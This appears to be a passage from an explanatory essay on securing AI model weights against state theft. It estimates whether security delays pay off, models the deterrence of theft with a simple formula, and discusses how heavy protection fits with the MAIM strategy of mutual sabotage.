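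The worked example about stolen weights can be used to estimate roughly whether stricter security is worth the delay. Suppose it slowed the owner's research by 10 per cent, so that the owner lost 1.2 months of progress over a year. If a stolen copy doubled the speed of the thief's research, as in the worse version of the example, the thief would make a lasting gain of four months. The security would then be worth the delay within a year if it cut the chance of a theft that year by more than 30 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 4). If the copy did not speed up the thief's research, the owner's lead would recover by itself, and the owner would need another reason to accept the delay, such as preventing an attack on the power grid.

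A company will usually accept less delay for security than the country would want, because the company loses customers if it falls behind a competitor, while the whole country bears the danger of a theft. This supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said the laboratories should have to do more. A rule that applied to every American developer would slow them all, so none would fall behind another because of it, though they might lose some of their lead over China. The companies have started to act without such a rule. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Rosen also wants the government to share classified warnings and expertise with the companies.

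Weak security makes a threat to retaliate less effective too. Let *q* be the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, *V* the value of the model to the thief, *d* the chance that Washington identifies and punishes the thief, *P* the harm from the punishment, and *k* the cost of trying. An attempt is worthwhile if

*qV* > *dP* + *k*.

In an invented example, *V* is 100, *P* is 40, *d* is one half and *k* is 1. If security is weak and *q* is 80 per cent, the thief expects to gain 80 and lose 21, so the attempt is worthwhile. To deter it by punishment alone, Washington would have to raise *P* above 158, almost four times the original level, and Beijing might not believe that Washington would carry out a punishment that harsh. If better security cut *q* to 20 per cent, the expected gain would fall to 20, slightly less than the expected loss, and the original punishment would be just enough.

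A country can deter an attack that it cannot stop. The threat of nuclear retaliation seems to have deterred a Soviet missile attack even though American cities had almost no protection against one. But everyone would have noticed a missile attack and known who launched it. A thief who copies weights from a badly monitored network may never be found out, which makes *d* smaller in the formula. Keeping better records of who opens a file and where it goes would therefore strengthen a threat to retaliate, even if the records did not prevent any thefts.

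Security and MAIM conflict in one way. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. A company at level 5 would be much harder to spy on and to sabotage quietly, which might alarm officials in Beijing. But even with the weights secured, the data centre's power lines and cooling equipment would still be outside and open to attack. The United States could therefore make its models much harder to steal without making its AI projects impossible to stop.
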